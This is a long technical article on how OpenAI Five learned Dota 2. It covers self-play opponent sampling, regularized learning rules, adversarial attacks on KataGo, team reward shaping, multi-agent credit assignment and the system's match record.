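$$p_i \cdot w_i \cdot \frac{\eta}{N p_i} = \frac{\eta}{N}\, w_i$$

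The probability of being drawn cancels out, so a version's score falls in proportion to the learner's win rate against it. Versions that are still hard to beat lose points slowly and stay in use. If two versions in a pool of 100 start with equal scores, and the learner beats one 95% of the time and the other 60% of the time, then after about 28,600 games against past opponents the system draws the harder one 2.7 times as often as the easier one.

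This equality holds only on average. In the same pool, a version with a 1% chance of selection loses 0.01 points when the learner beats it, while one with a 0.01% chance loses a full point, cutting its weight to 37% of what it was. Scores never rise, so an old version that becomes hard to beat again is selected more often only as the other versions' scores fall.

Berner and colleagues found that early in training, when the agent improved fast, the past opponents it faced were mostly recent versions of itself. Later they were spread over many more past versions, which suggests that progress had slowed. The paper gives no comparison with a run that lacked past opponents, so it is unknown how much the 20% of games against them contributed.

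### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2019, trained a population of agents, called a league, in which some agents learned to beat particular subsets of the others. Straka and colleagues list three roles: main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters. The exploiters search for weaknesses, and the agents that have those weaknesses must learn to fix them. A single learner doesn't get this benefit from playing its past versions, since none of them trained to attack it.

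AlphaStar also used prioritized fictitious self-play, which draws past opponents according to how hard they are now. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to a simulated team of drones chasing another drone. They drew each past opponent with probability proportional to

$$f(x) = (1-x)^2$$

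where $x$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the learner does against that opponent. If $x$ is simply the win rate, an opponent that the learner beats 60% of the time comes up 64 times as often as one it beats 95% of the time. This ratio changes as soon as the win rates do, whereas OpenAI's scores carry their history with them. Gavin and Bronz found that the scheme made their drones more robust against varied opponents. They played half of their games against the latest opponent and half against past ones.

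Comparing OpenAI Five with AlphaStar does not show whether AlphaStar's league was worth its complexity, because the two systems played different games and only AlphaStar learned from human replays.

### Damping the cycle

Another approach leaves the opponents alone and changes the learning rule. Magnetic mirror descent, a method from 2023, is a clear example. Rudolph and colleagues write its update as

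$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)] - \alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \frac{1}{s}\,\text{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

Here $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ against the current opponent, and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The second term pulls the policy toward a reference policy $\rho$, such as one that chooses every action equally often, with strength $\alpha$. The third term keeps the policy close to the previous one, and a larger $s$ allows bigger steps.

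Rock-paper-scissors shows why the pull matters. If a learner plays itself with a policy close to one third each, every update multiplies its distance from that mix by about

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+s^2/3}}{1+\alpha s}$$

With no pull ($\alpha = 0$), the factor is greater than 1 and the policy spirals outward. At $s = 0.1$, a small deviation grows fivefold in 1,000 updates. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it shrinks to about 4% of its original size over the same 1,000 updates. For small $\alpha$, the policy spirals inward only if the step size $s$ is less than about $6\alpha$, so a larger step size needs a stronger pull.

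In rock-paper-scissors, the pull toward the reference policy does no harm because the reference is also the best strategy. In most games, it draws the policy away from the best strategy, so developers have to weaken the pull or move the reference. DeepNash, which DeepMind built for the board game Stratego in 2022, moves the reference. Its method, regularized Nash dynamics, finds a stable policy with the pull in place, makes that policy the new reference, and repeats.

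PPO's entropy bonus and clipping gave OpenAI Five rough versions of both terms. These may have damped some cycles, though OpenAI tuned the entropy bonus for exploration.

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, were the first to prove that a policy-gradient method in self-play converges to a regularized Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. A regularized equilibrium is an equilibrium of the game with a regularization term added to the payoffs. Best-iterate convergence means that some policy reached during training comes close to this equilibrium, though not necessarily the last one.

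The most striking results come from Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, and learns the opponent's pieces mainly by fighting them. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash reached third place on the Gravon website and won nearly every match against earlier programs. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues then built Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), which takes large steps under a strong pull early in training and reduces both over time.

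| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 GPUs for a week, and 4 more for four days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Record against people | 42 wins in 50 games on Gravon; 19 wins and 9 losses at the 2023 world championship | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against Pim Niemeijer; 38 wins and 2 losses at the 2025 world championship |

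Sokota and colleagues estimated DeepNash's cost partly from what one of its developers remembered. They argue that few top players still used Gravon by 2022. They asked DeepMind for a match between their program and DeepNash, but DeepNash's code no longer worked.

Niemeijer has won four world championships. The 20 games took three weeks, and he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. His winning only one game is therefore good evidence that Ataraxos has no weakness that an expert can easily find. Not all of its strength comes from self-play, because Ataraxos also searches before each move, which added about 120 Elo points to the strength of its network.

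Training was sensitive to the balance between pull and step size. When Sokota and colleagues weakened the pull too quickly, the network improved rapidly at first, then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. The same method also beat the best earlier programs at dou dizhu, a card game in which two players cooperate against a third, although the two-player proofs do not cover that case.

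### Are past opponents necessary?

Rudolph and colleagues tested whether well-tuned policy-gradient methods can match methods built on game theory. They used five two-player games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. A player can face 6 million to 27 million distinct situations in these games, but the games are still small enough to compute exploitability exactly. For each game, they tried seven algorithms with 50 settings each, running every setting three times, then ran each algorithm's best five settings ten more times. This made 7,000 runs in total.

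PPO and two similar methods, one of them magnetic mirror descent, did best. The algorithms based on fictitious play, double oracle and CFR did not beat them, and those based on double oracle and CFR were mostly far behind. DeepNash's method came close in some cases.

Rudolph and colleagues expected this result and tuned the competing methods themselves, though they published every run. They tested only one algorithm from each of the three game-theoretic families, four of the five games are alike, and each run lasted only 10 million steps. Their PPO also used a stronger entropy bonus than is usual in single-player problems. The study therefore supports self-play with a strong entropy bonus, but provides little evidence about naive self-play or OpenAI's mixture of current and past opponents.

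Generals.io is closer to Dota 2, with fog of war, real-time play and self-play games of about 730 turns. Straka and colleagues trained their program for seven days on four GPUs, playing it only against its current version and rewarding it only for wins and losses. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

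An earlier program for the same game had needed human replays, extra rewards and a population of three agents. Its developers reported that without the extra rewards, self-play settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. The same method later worked with more training and a better setup.

Straka and colleagues also averaged the network's parameters, which takes little computation. They deployed a running average over roughly the last 1,000 iterations. From iteration 4,000 on, it beat the latest network by 65 Elo points on average, equivalent to winning about 59% of games. They suggest that the averaged network keeps skills against opponents that the current network no longer meets. The guarantee of fictitious play does not carry over, because it applies to averaging strategies rather than parameters. Sokota and colleagues found a smaller benefit, mainly less variation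 between runs.

These results show that self-play in two-player games does not always need a pool of past opponents. Straka and colleagues left the game's two-against-two mode to future work, and an agent that beats people could still be highly exploitable.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned through self-play and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that won over 97% of its games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary does not play Go well. It steers the game toward positions in which KataGo has a ring-shaped group of stones, misjudges the danger to it, and loses the whole group. Human experts have used the same method to beat KataGo without a computer's help. Researchers call it the cyclic attack because of the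 group's shape, not because it involves strategic cycles. This failure does not come from hidden information, since Go has none.

The 97% win rate against KataGo means that KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the same calculation, OpenAI Five's was at least 0.96, since Rerun beat its final version in over 98% of games. But Rerun was a better player overall, whereas the program that beat KataGo was a weak one. High exploitability can therefore reflect either general weakness or a specific flaw in otherwise strong play, and ratings from games between normal players can miss the flaw entirely.

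Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had already begun starting a small share of self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The resulting network never lost to the original adversary. But after more training, which used 8% as much computation as the defense, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variant of its old strategy. Another adversary found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

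For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computation, still won 81% of games against the final version. The new attacker did worse when KataGo searched more moves ahead. The ring attack also beat the third defense, which replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a design suited to local patterns, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

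With the network design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An opponent that plays exactly like the learner has the same blind spots, so neither side sets the trap. Playing against past versions protects against forgetting, but it cannot teach the learner to counter a strategy that no version has tried. OpenAI Five's pool of past versions had the same limit. When OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five in April 2019, 29 teams beat it, as a later section describes.

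## How do five copies of one network learn to act as a team?

Self-play gives a team opponents near its own level, but the five heroes must also learn to help each other. All five act at once, and the game returns a single result. After a win, the result alone does not show which heroes played well, so training can strengthen bad habits along with good ones.

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) explains why a shared reward makes learning hard. Every agent tries random actions during training, so if all agents receive the same reward, each one's reward also varies with its teammates' experiments. This noise grows with team size. Rewarding each agent for its own results removes the noise, but then no agent has a reason to make a sacrifice that helps the others. OpenAI Five mixed individual and shared rewards and changed the proportions during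 training.

### The shaped reward

Members of OpenAI's team wrote a list of rewarded events at the start of the project, based on their own knowledge of Dota 2, and later made only minor changes. The main entries were these:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks, a building in the enemy base | 6 | every hero on the team |
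| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | every hero on the team |
| Taking the Aegis, an item that Roshan drops | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | the hero who gains it |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | the hero who gains it |
| Gaining or losing health | up to 2 for a full health bar | the hero affected |
| Dying | −1 | the hero who dies |

Killing an enemy hero carries a penalty of 0.6, because the gold and experience from the kill already earn a large reward. Health counts most when a hero has little left. Losing the first quarter of a full health bar lowers the reward by about 0.25, while losing the last quarter lowers it by about 0.93.

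OpenAI then adjusted the rewards in two ways, one of which was to subtract the enemy team's average reward from each hero's. If every hero on both sides spends a few quiet minutes gathering 500 gold, each earns 3 points, and the subtraction cancels them. Without it, both teams could collect reward by leaving each other alone, and self-play might settle into doing that.

The other adjustment shrinks rewards as the game goes on. Heroes become so powerful that late fights produce far more gold and experience than early ones, and training would otherwise concentrate on the end of the game. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

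$$0.6^{\,T/10}$$

where $T$ is the number of minutes since the game began. After 30 minutes the factor is 0.216, so a barracks is worth 1.3 instead of 6, while a win is still worth 5.

Extra rewards can teach an agent to collect them instead of winning. A known remedy is to score each situation with a fixed formula and reward the agent only for changes in that score. Returning to an earlier situation then gives no net reward, and the best policy stays the same. OpenAI loosely based its extra rewards on this idea, but Berner and colleagues note that they are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

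### Team spirit

Team spirit, written $\tau$, sets how much of each hero's reward its teammates share. If $\rho_i$ is hero $i$'s own reward and $\bar\rho$ is the average over the five heroes, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

With $\tau = 0$, each hero gets only its own reward. With $\tau = 1$, all five get the average.

Suppose a hero dies to protect a teammate, who earns 300 gold as a result. Leaving out all other terms, the dying hero's own reward is −1, the teammate's is 300 × 0.006 = 1.8, and the other three heroes get 0. The average is 0.8 / 5 = 0.16, so the dying hero receives

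$$r = -(1-\tau) + 0.16\,\tau = -1 + 1.16\,\tau$$

The sacrifice breaks even for the dying hero at $\tau \approx 0.86$. Below that value, the immediate reward discourages a trade that benefits the team.

| Team spirit | Dying hero | Teammate who earns the gold | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.65 | 1.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | −0.42 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | −0.07 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
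| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Some cooperation is rewarded at any level of team spirit because every hero receives the full reward for a tower. A hero who dies so that the team can destroy an outer tower gets −1 + 2.25 = 1.25 even at $\tau = 0$. Team spirit matters for gold, experience, health and deaths, which are listed as individual rewards. When OpenAI first rewarded its heroes only for their own results, they learned to steal kills from each other.

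### Why team spirit started low

Winning is a team result, so $\tau = 1$ matches the real goal best. But OpenAI started the main run at 0.3 and raised $\tau$ to 1 over time. Berner and colleagues explain that low team spirit makes the gradient less noisy early in training, when each hero still has to learn to move, fight and use its abilities.

A simplified calculation shows how much noise sharing adds. Assume that a hero's action affects only its own reward and that the five heroes' rewards vary independently by the same amount. The hero's own reward then enters $r_i$ with weight $1 - 0.8\tau$, and each teammate's reward enters as pure noise with weight $\tau/5$. To learn equally well from the noisier signal, the hero needs more data by a factor of

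$$1 + \frac{0.16\,\tau^2}{(1-0.8\,\tau)^2}$$

This factor is 1.02 at $\tau = 0.3$, 1.11 at 0.5, 1.8 at 0.8 and 5 at 1. Under these assumptions, moderate sharing barely raises it, and most of the increase comes as $\tau$ approaches 1. Heroes in the actual game affect each other's rewards, which is the reason to share them, but a beginner that cannot yet hit a creep can do little to help its teammates.

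OpenAI's experiments are consistent with this. In small runs covering about the first week of training, $\tau = 0$ reached a rating of about 125 fastest, and $\tau = 0.5$ reached 150 and 175 fastest. Berner and colleagues expect $\tau = 1$ to be best later in training, but they did not test this. Rerun gives some reason for doubt. Its team spirit rose only to 0.8, beginning on day 13 at a rating of 210, yet it became much stronger than the final OpenAI Five. Rerun also differed in other ways, so the comparison shows only that an agent can reach that level without full sharing.

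OpenAI also briefly drew team spirit at random for each game from four values and told the network which one applied, hoping it would learn different styles from selfish and selfless games. This abandoned experiment left behind the 128 parameters that the agent played better without. OpenAI suspects that training didn't learn to ignore them because the shaped reward stayed about the same while the win rate rose.

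### One player with five bodies?

Teamwork was easier for OpenAI Five to learn than it would be for five unrelated agents because its copies had identical parameters, received nearly identical observations, and shared some information through a pooling layer.

Because the copies share parameters, every hero's experience trains the same network, and a single update changes how all five heroes behave. When a habit requires two heroes to act in matching ways, both can therefore learn it at once. The copies still play different parts because each receives a description of its own hero. OpenAI drew the heroes for each training game at random from a pool of 17, which allows 6,188 different teams of five, so the network had to learn how to divide roles within almost any group.

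Irpan (2018), a machine-learning researcher, had expected the problem to require at least some communication, such as each agent seeing every teammate's action at every step. Irpan found that the June 2018 system had only five separate networks choosing their own actions. In the final network, the pooling layer could pass similar information between heroes, since its input can include each hero's previous action.

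The five copies have so much in common that they resemble a single player, but each still chooses its own action without knowing what the others are about to do. Li and colleagues distinguish centralized execution, in which all agents act on shared global information, from decentralized execution, in which each agent acts on its own observations. Most of the game-playing systems they reviewed combine centralized training with decentralized execution. OpenAI Five is close to centralized execution in what its copies know.

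Suppose two heroes can each stun the same enemy, and a second stun would be wasted. One player controlling both heroes would use exactly one stun. If two copies of the network each independently stun with probability one half, the team uses exactly one stun only half the time. The copies can solve this with a convention, a habit that works only if both follow it, such as letting the hero nearer to the enemy go first. Both copies see the same distances and run the same network, so each can work out which hero should go first.

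A fixed habit fails when the team must be unpredictable. For example, five heroes may want to attack together in the top lane half the time and the bottom lane the other half, so that the enemy cannot prepare. One player controlling all five could flip a single coin, but if five copies each flip their own, they all pick the same lane only one time in 16. In a real game the copies can recover, since they see each other's positions 7.5 times a second and can follow whichever hero moves first, but the enemy may see that hero move too.

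The description therefore fits OpenAI Five's knowledge and habits better than its choices. In MIT Technology Review's *A team of AI algorithms just crushed expert humans*, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, said that OpenAI had replaced one copy with a human player, who reported feeling very well supported. This suggests the copies' teamwork did not depend entirely on having identical partners, but it is one player's impression, reported secondhand. A later section covers stronger evidence about unfamiliar partners.

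### The tactics that emerged

Blitz, a professional Dota commentator who played against the June 2018 version, said, "It feels like five selfless players that know a good general strategy." That version often gave up its own safe lane, where its heroes could most easily gather gold, to control the enemy's. OpenAI noted that professional teams had adopted this strategy only in the previous few years. Nobody had programmed the strategy or shown the system human games.

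At one stage, all five heroes preferred to stay together in one lane and fight anyone who came near. This brought quick rewards but gave up the gold and experience in the other two lanes. The habit was also hard to unlearn. A single hero who leaves the group misses its fights and weakens the remaining four, so splitting up probably helps only if several heroes do it at once.

OpenAI responded by assigning each hero to a random subset of lanes at the start of every training game and penalizing it for leaving them before a randomly chosen time. The penalty was 0.15 points per second, so a hero lost 9 points for a minute outside its lanes, nearly twice the reward for winning the game. Berner and colleagues later trained one agent with lane assignments and one without, and found little difference. They concluded that the penalty may not have been necessary in the end. They tested only early training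 with the final system, though, so the penalty may still have helped when OpenAI introduced it.

The distribution of gold also changed. The June 2018 version gave support heroes, who usually leave the gold to others, unusually large amounts early in the game. Later versions concentrated resources on the strongest heroes, as human teams do. Rising team spirit may be part of the reason. At $\tau = 0$, a hero loses reward when it leaves a creep to a teammate, but at $\tau = 1$ it receives the same immediate reward whoever gets the gold, so it benefits most when the gold goes to the hero who can do most with it. OpenAI did not test this explanation.

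The final version of OpenAI Five moved heroes back and forth across the map much more often than human teams, which usually keep heroes in one area and reassign them only occasionally. Its heroes attacked at low health when human players would have retreated, and they used powerful abilities with long recharge times more readily than human players. Berner and colleagues caution that such descriptions are hard to make rigorous and that the shaped reward probably influenced the style.

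OpenAI also scripted part of the teamwork by writing fixed rules for buying items. One rule assigned certain heroes to buy items for the whole team, such as wards. Following human custom, these were the heroes that the network predicted would be the poorest on the team at the end of the game.

### Reading plans from the network's memory

An observer can't tell whether a hero walking toward a tower is planning an attack or only passing by. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for plans in the LSTM, the part of the network that stores its memory. They trained small networks, called decoders, to predict future events from that memory, such as whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular building.

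During training, the system only had 34-second pieces of games, and many events happened after a piece had ended. Raiman and colleagues solved this in the same way that a value function handles distant rewards. The target for the prediction was 1 at the moment of the event and shrank for every step before it:

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\, x_t), \qquad \gamma = 1 - \tfrac{1}{900}$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise. The target is about 0.78 half a minute before the event and 0.61 a minute before. At the end of a piece, the decoder's prediction replaced the unknown future value.

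Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games, using memories from different stages of training. Predictions of the team's own attacks were best after about 10,000 versions of the network, while predictions of enemy attacks kept improving until the last version, at 56,000. They conclude that the agent planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the heroes were ready to make it. By the time the heroes were ready, the predictions included towers inside OG's base, which the heroes attacked 29 seconds later. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a base tower until an OG hero came to defend it. Each copy made its own predictions, and these were mostly consistent. Berner and colleagues found that for several buildings in the first game,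 all five copies correctly predicted that they would take part in the attack. For a few others, one or two copies predicted that they would not, and their heroes were busy elsewhere on the map.

This is good evidence that the memory contains information about what the team will do next, but weaker evidence that the network makes a plan and then follows it. Five healthy heroes near a damaged tower will probably attack it, and a decoder could learn that from the situation alone. Raiman and colleagues did not compare their decoders with a predictor given only the game state, which would have separated the two explanations.

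### Learning from wins alone

In a small run that rewarded only winning and losing, OpenAI tested whether the heroes needed the list of rewards to learn teamwork. All five heroes get the same reward for a win or a loss, so this run had full sharing from the start, whatever the value of $\tau$. Since the only reward came at the end of a game, OpenAI also lengthened the horizon from 180 seconds to one hour.

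The agent trained without the shaped reward reached a rating of 155 and consistently beat a scripted player rated about 100. It needed far more training data than an agent with the shaped reward. Berner and colleagues watched its games and judged that it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights near the end, when actions are closest to the result.

Heroes could therefore begin to cooperate without the shaped reward, though it made learning much faster. The run stopped far below the rating of 254 reached by the version that beat OG, so it does not show that training on wins alone could produce play at that level. Similarly, in OpenAI's earlier work on one-against-one Dota 2, an agent trained only on wins learned about ten times more slowly and partly stalled, ending at about the level of semi-professionals.

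### Other ways to assign credit

OpenAI Five used a hand-written list to assign rewards to each player. Other researchers have tried to make the learning algorithm estimate each player's contribution from a single team reward.

Foerster and colleagues proposed counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA. It asks how much better the team did than it would have done if one agent had acted differently. During training, COMA learns a critic $Q(s, \mathbf{u})$, a function that estimates the team's return when the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{u}$ in state $s$. The advantage of agent $a$ is

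$$A^a = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u' \mid h^a)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, u')\big)$$

where $h^a$ is what the agent has observed and $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ stands for its teammates' actions. The sum is the team's expected return if agent $a$ had drawn a new action from its policy $\pi^a$ while its teammates did the same as before.

Suppose a hero attacks a tower, and the critic estimates the team's return at 3, compared with 1 if the hero had retreated. If the hero attacks half the time and retreats otherwise, the average over its two actions is 2, so attacking has an advantage of +1. A teammate gathering gold across the map made no difference to the result, so its average is 3 and its advantage is 0. Under a plain shared reward, both would have received the same credit.

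Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small battles in the strategy game StarCraft. Each agent controlled one unit, saw only as far as its weapons could reach, and received the same reward as its teammates. The table gives average win percentages against the game's built-in AI.

| Units on each side | Simple script | Each agent has its own critic (better of two versions) | Shared critic without the counterfactual | COMA |
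|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

COMA's counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 points over the same kind of critic without it. In the battle with mixed units, COMA still lost to a script that attacks one enemy at a time.

Later work found problems with COMA. *Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that holding teammates' actions fixed at whatever they happened to be leaves in the noise from their exploration. An attack that is usually right gets a bad score if two teammates happened to wander off at that moment. A tutorial, *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), also calls basing the critic on the true state incorrect, and describes a version that uses the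 agents' combined observations instead.

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, took a different route. Each agent learns its own value function $Q_a$, which scores its own actions. A mixing network combines these scores into an estimate for the whole team, $Q_{tot}$, under one constraint:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0$$

Raising any agent's score can never lower the team's, so each agent can pick its own highest-scoring action and the five choices together give the highest team score, without a search through all the combinations. An earlier method, value decomposition networks (VDN), added the agents' scores to get the team's.

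A small game shows what the mixing network adds. One agent first chooses between two payoff tables, and then both agents choose A or B. The first table always gives 7. The second gives 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. VDN adds one score per agent, and no such sum can match the second table. It estimated that table's best payoff as 6.5, so it chose the first table and earned 7. QMIX learned the correct values and earned 8, the highest possible payoff.

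QMIX cannot exactly represent a case in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. The two stuns are such a case, since using one helps if the teammate holds back and is wasteful otherwise. QMIX still did best on every map in StarCraft II battles, and its lead over VDN was largest where the units were of different types. It learned, for example, to have its zealots block the enemy's zealots while its stalkers, which are vulnerable to zealots, fired from a safe distance.

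For several years, researchers favored methods like QMIX for teams and assumed that PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, needed too much data. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption on a desktop computer with one GPU. In its version of PPO, called MAPPO, the agents share parameters and a team reward, and the value function receives information about the whole game that the individual agents lack. This is possible because the value function is used only in training.

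MAPPO's median win rate matched or beat QMIX's on all 23 StarCraft II maps. Both won nearly all their games on most maps, but they differed on a few hard ones, such as 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots, where MAPPO won 88% of games and QMIX 9%. PPO agents whose value functions saw only their own observations did almost as well as MAPPO, winning 84% on that map. So a simple method with no explicit credit assignment was enough for these battles, and giving the value function extra information helped only sometimes.

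OpenAI Five falls between these two versions of PPO. Its value function had access to everything its own team could see, but not to enemies in the fog. AlphaStar's value function had access to the full state of the game during training, which Berner and colleagues describe as a promising change for Dota 2. OpenAI Five also trained on batches of several million moments of play, over which the random variation that COMA tries to subtract largely averages out. Few researchers could afford the computation needed to produce batches that large.

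No single method comes out best in recent comparisons. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that COMA did poorly on every task in two sets of StarCraft II battles. MAPPO did well on two tasks, but MACA, a new method that builds on counterfactual credit, beat it on those tasks by a statistically significant margin. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) tested agents whose interests only partly agree. In one group of its games, COMA ranked second of 16 methods, QMIX seventh and MAPPO fourteenth, just above random play. Dota 2 teammates have no such conflict of interest, so the StarCraft results are the better guide to Dota 2 and similar games.

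*Coordination Matters* (2026) still uses QMIX, MAPPO and independent PPO as standard baselines, and measures how often agents get in each other's way as well as how much reward they earn. In *MARS-RA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call credit assignment a fundamental challenge and use large multimodal models, which process both images and text, to judge which of two agents contributed more. They convert these comparisons into scores and use the scores for potential-based reward shaping, a method OpenAI loosely followed when it wrote its list of rewards by hand.

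## How well did OpenAI Five play, and under which rules?

OpenAI Five played 24 major games against human teams between June 2018 and April 2019 and won 19 of them. All five losses came in August 2018. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept training the network and brought the rules closer to those of normal Dota 2, though they never fully matched, so each result applies to the version of the system and the rules used at the time.

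### The match record

The table condenses the list of games that Berner and colleagues published.

| Date | Opponent | Result | Minutes per win | Minutes per loss | Choice of heroes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 6, 2018 | An internal team and an audience team | 4–0 | 15, 21, 24, 32 | | Same heroes on both sides |
| August 5, 2018 | Commentators' team (the "Benchmark") | 2–1 | 22, 25 | 36 | Draft; audience chose OpenAI Five's heroes in game 3 |
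| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | 17 | 39, 49 | Draft |
| August 22, 2018 | paiN Gaming, at The International | 0–1 | | 52 | Set in advance by a third party |
| August 23, 2018 | Chinese star players, at The International | 0–1 | | 46 | Set in advance by a third party |
| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | 32, 48, 49 | | Two preset line-ups, one draft |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | 24, 25, 26, 28 | | One preset line-up, one draft, two with the same heroes on both sides |
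| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | 17, 28, 32 | | Draft |
| April 13, 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 21, 38 | | Draft |

The opponents became much stronger during August 2018. The Benchmark team ranked in the top 0.05% of players, according to OpenAI (2018), and four of its five members had played professionally. paiN Gaming was one of the 18 best teams in the world. Irpan noted that OpenAI announced 2–0 wins over Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance at the match with OG. OpenAI Five also won the four additional games against those teams in the published list.

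In June, the system could play only five heroes, and OpenAI banned invisibility. By August it could play 18, and the teams drafted their heroes. For the match against OG the pool was 17, because Valve had greatly changed the abilities of one hero, Lich.

The rules also changed the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. A team normally has one courier, which the enemy can kill. Until mid-August 2018, OpenAI gave every hero its own invulnerable courier. These couriers brought a constant supply of healing items, so OpenAI Five's heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat and recover. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) traces the system's high-pressure style to this. OpenAI switched to a single courier less than a week before the game against paiN Gaming.

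OpenAI's change log also lists the removal of "cheating" observations on the same day, August 18. The Benchmark and the games against Team Secret took place before that change.

### Why it lost in August 2018

The Wire listed the single courier among the reasons for OpenAI Five's defeats at The International. OpenAI disagreed, and an earlier result supports its view, since the system had already lost two of three games to Team Secret under the five-courier rules.

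In August, OpenAI Five won three games in 17 to 25 minutes and lost five that lasted 36 to 52 minutes. OpenAI reported that the system had kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games at The International. The Wire described heroes who fought together flawlessly but were reluctant to split up, even when they needed to cover more of the map. This matches the heroes' early habit of staying in one group, which OpenAI had tried to break with lane assignments.

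One of the five losses, the third Benchmark game, has a different explanation. The audience deliberately picked bad heroes for OpenAI Five, and the network's estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9% at the start.

In October, the system beat Team Lithium in games of 48 and 49 minutes, so it could win long games by then. The length of the games does not show whether it was ever far behind.

### The match against OG

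According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose its heroes for the first game to exploit what it saw as OpenAI Five's weaknesses against early surprise attacks and unpredictable play. One OG player used Riki, a hero who can turn invisible. About five minutes in, OG killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes in quick succession, and the network's estimate of its chance of winning dropped.

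About 18 minutes in, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row, grouped its own heroes in the middle lane and advanced. An OpenAI researcher recalled, in a Reddit question-and-answer session hosted by a colleague, nadipity, that the network's estimate of its chance of winning reached 95% when the game still looked even to most people watching. "We just had to split them up and exploit their flaws," Johan "N0tail" Sundstein of OG told The Register (2019) about the first game. The second game lasted just 21 minutes, and Sundstein said only that it was rough.

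Dotabuff (2019), a Dota statistics site, noted that from about level nine, OpenAI Five paid to revive most of its heroes as soon as they died. Human players who do this so early have usually lost their temper. OpenAI Five could afford it because gold was spread fairly evenly among its heroes, and it kept the whole team on the map. Irpan was less sure that the habit was good strategy, since the system also did other odd things and won anyway.

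### What two wins can show

Suppose OpenAI Five had the same probability $p$ of winning each game. It would then win $n$ games in a row with probability $p^n$, so two equally strong teams would produce a 2–0 result for OpenAI Five one time in four. The lowest $p$ that still gives a run of $n$ wins a 5% chance is

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

Two wins over OG are weak evidence alone, because the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the win rate after two wins in two games is only 22%. But OpenAI Five won all 12 of its major games after August 2018, which raises the bound to 78%. This calculation treats four teams and several versions of the network as if they were the same, but the last version was the strongest, so the bound is probably not too high for that version.

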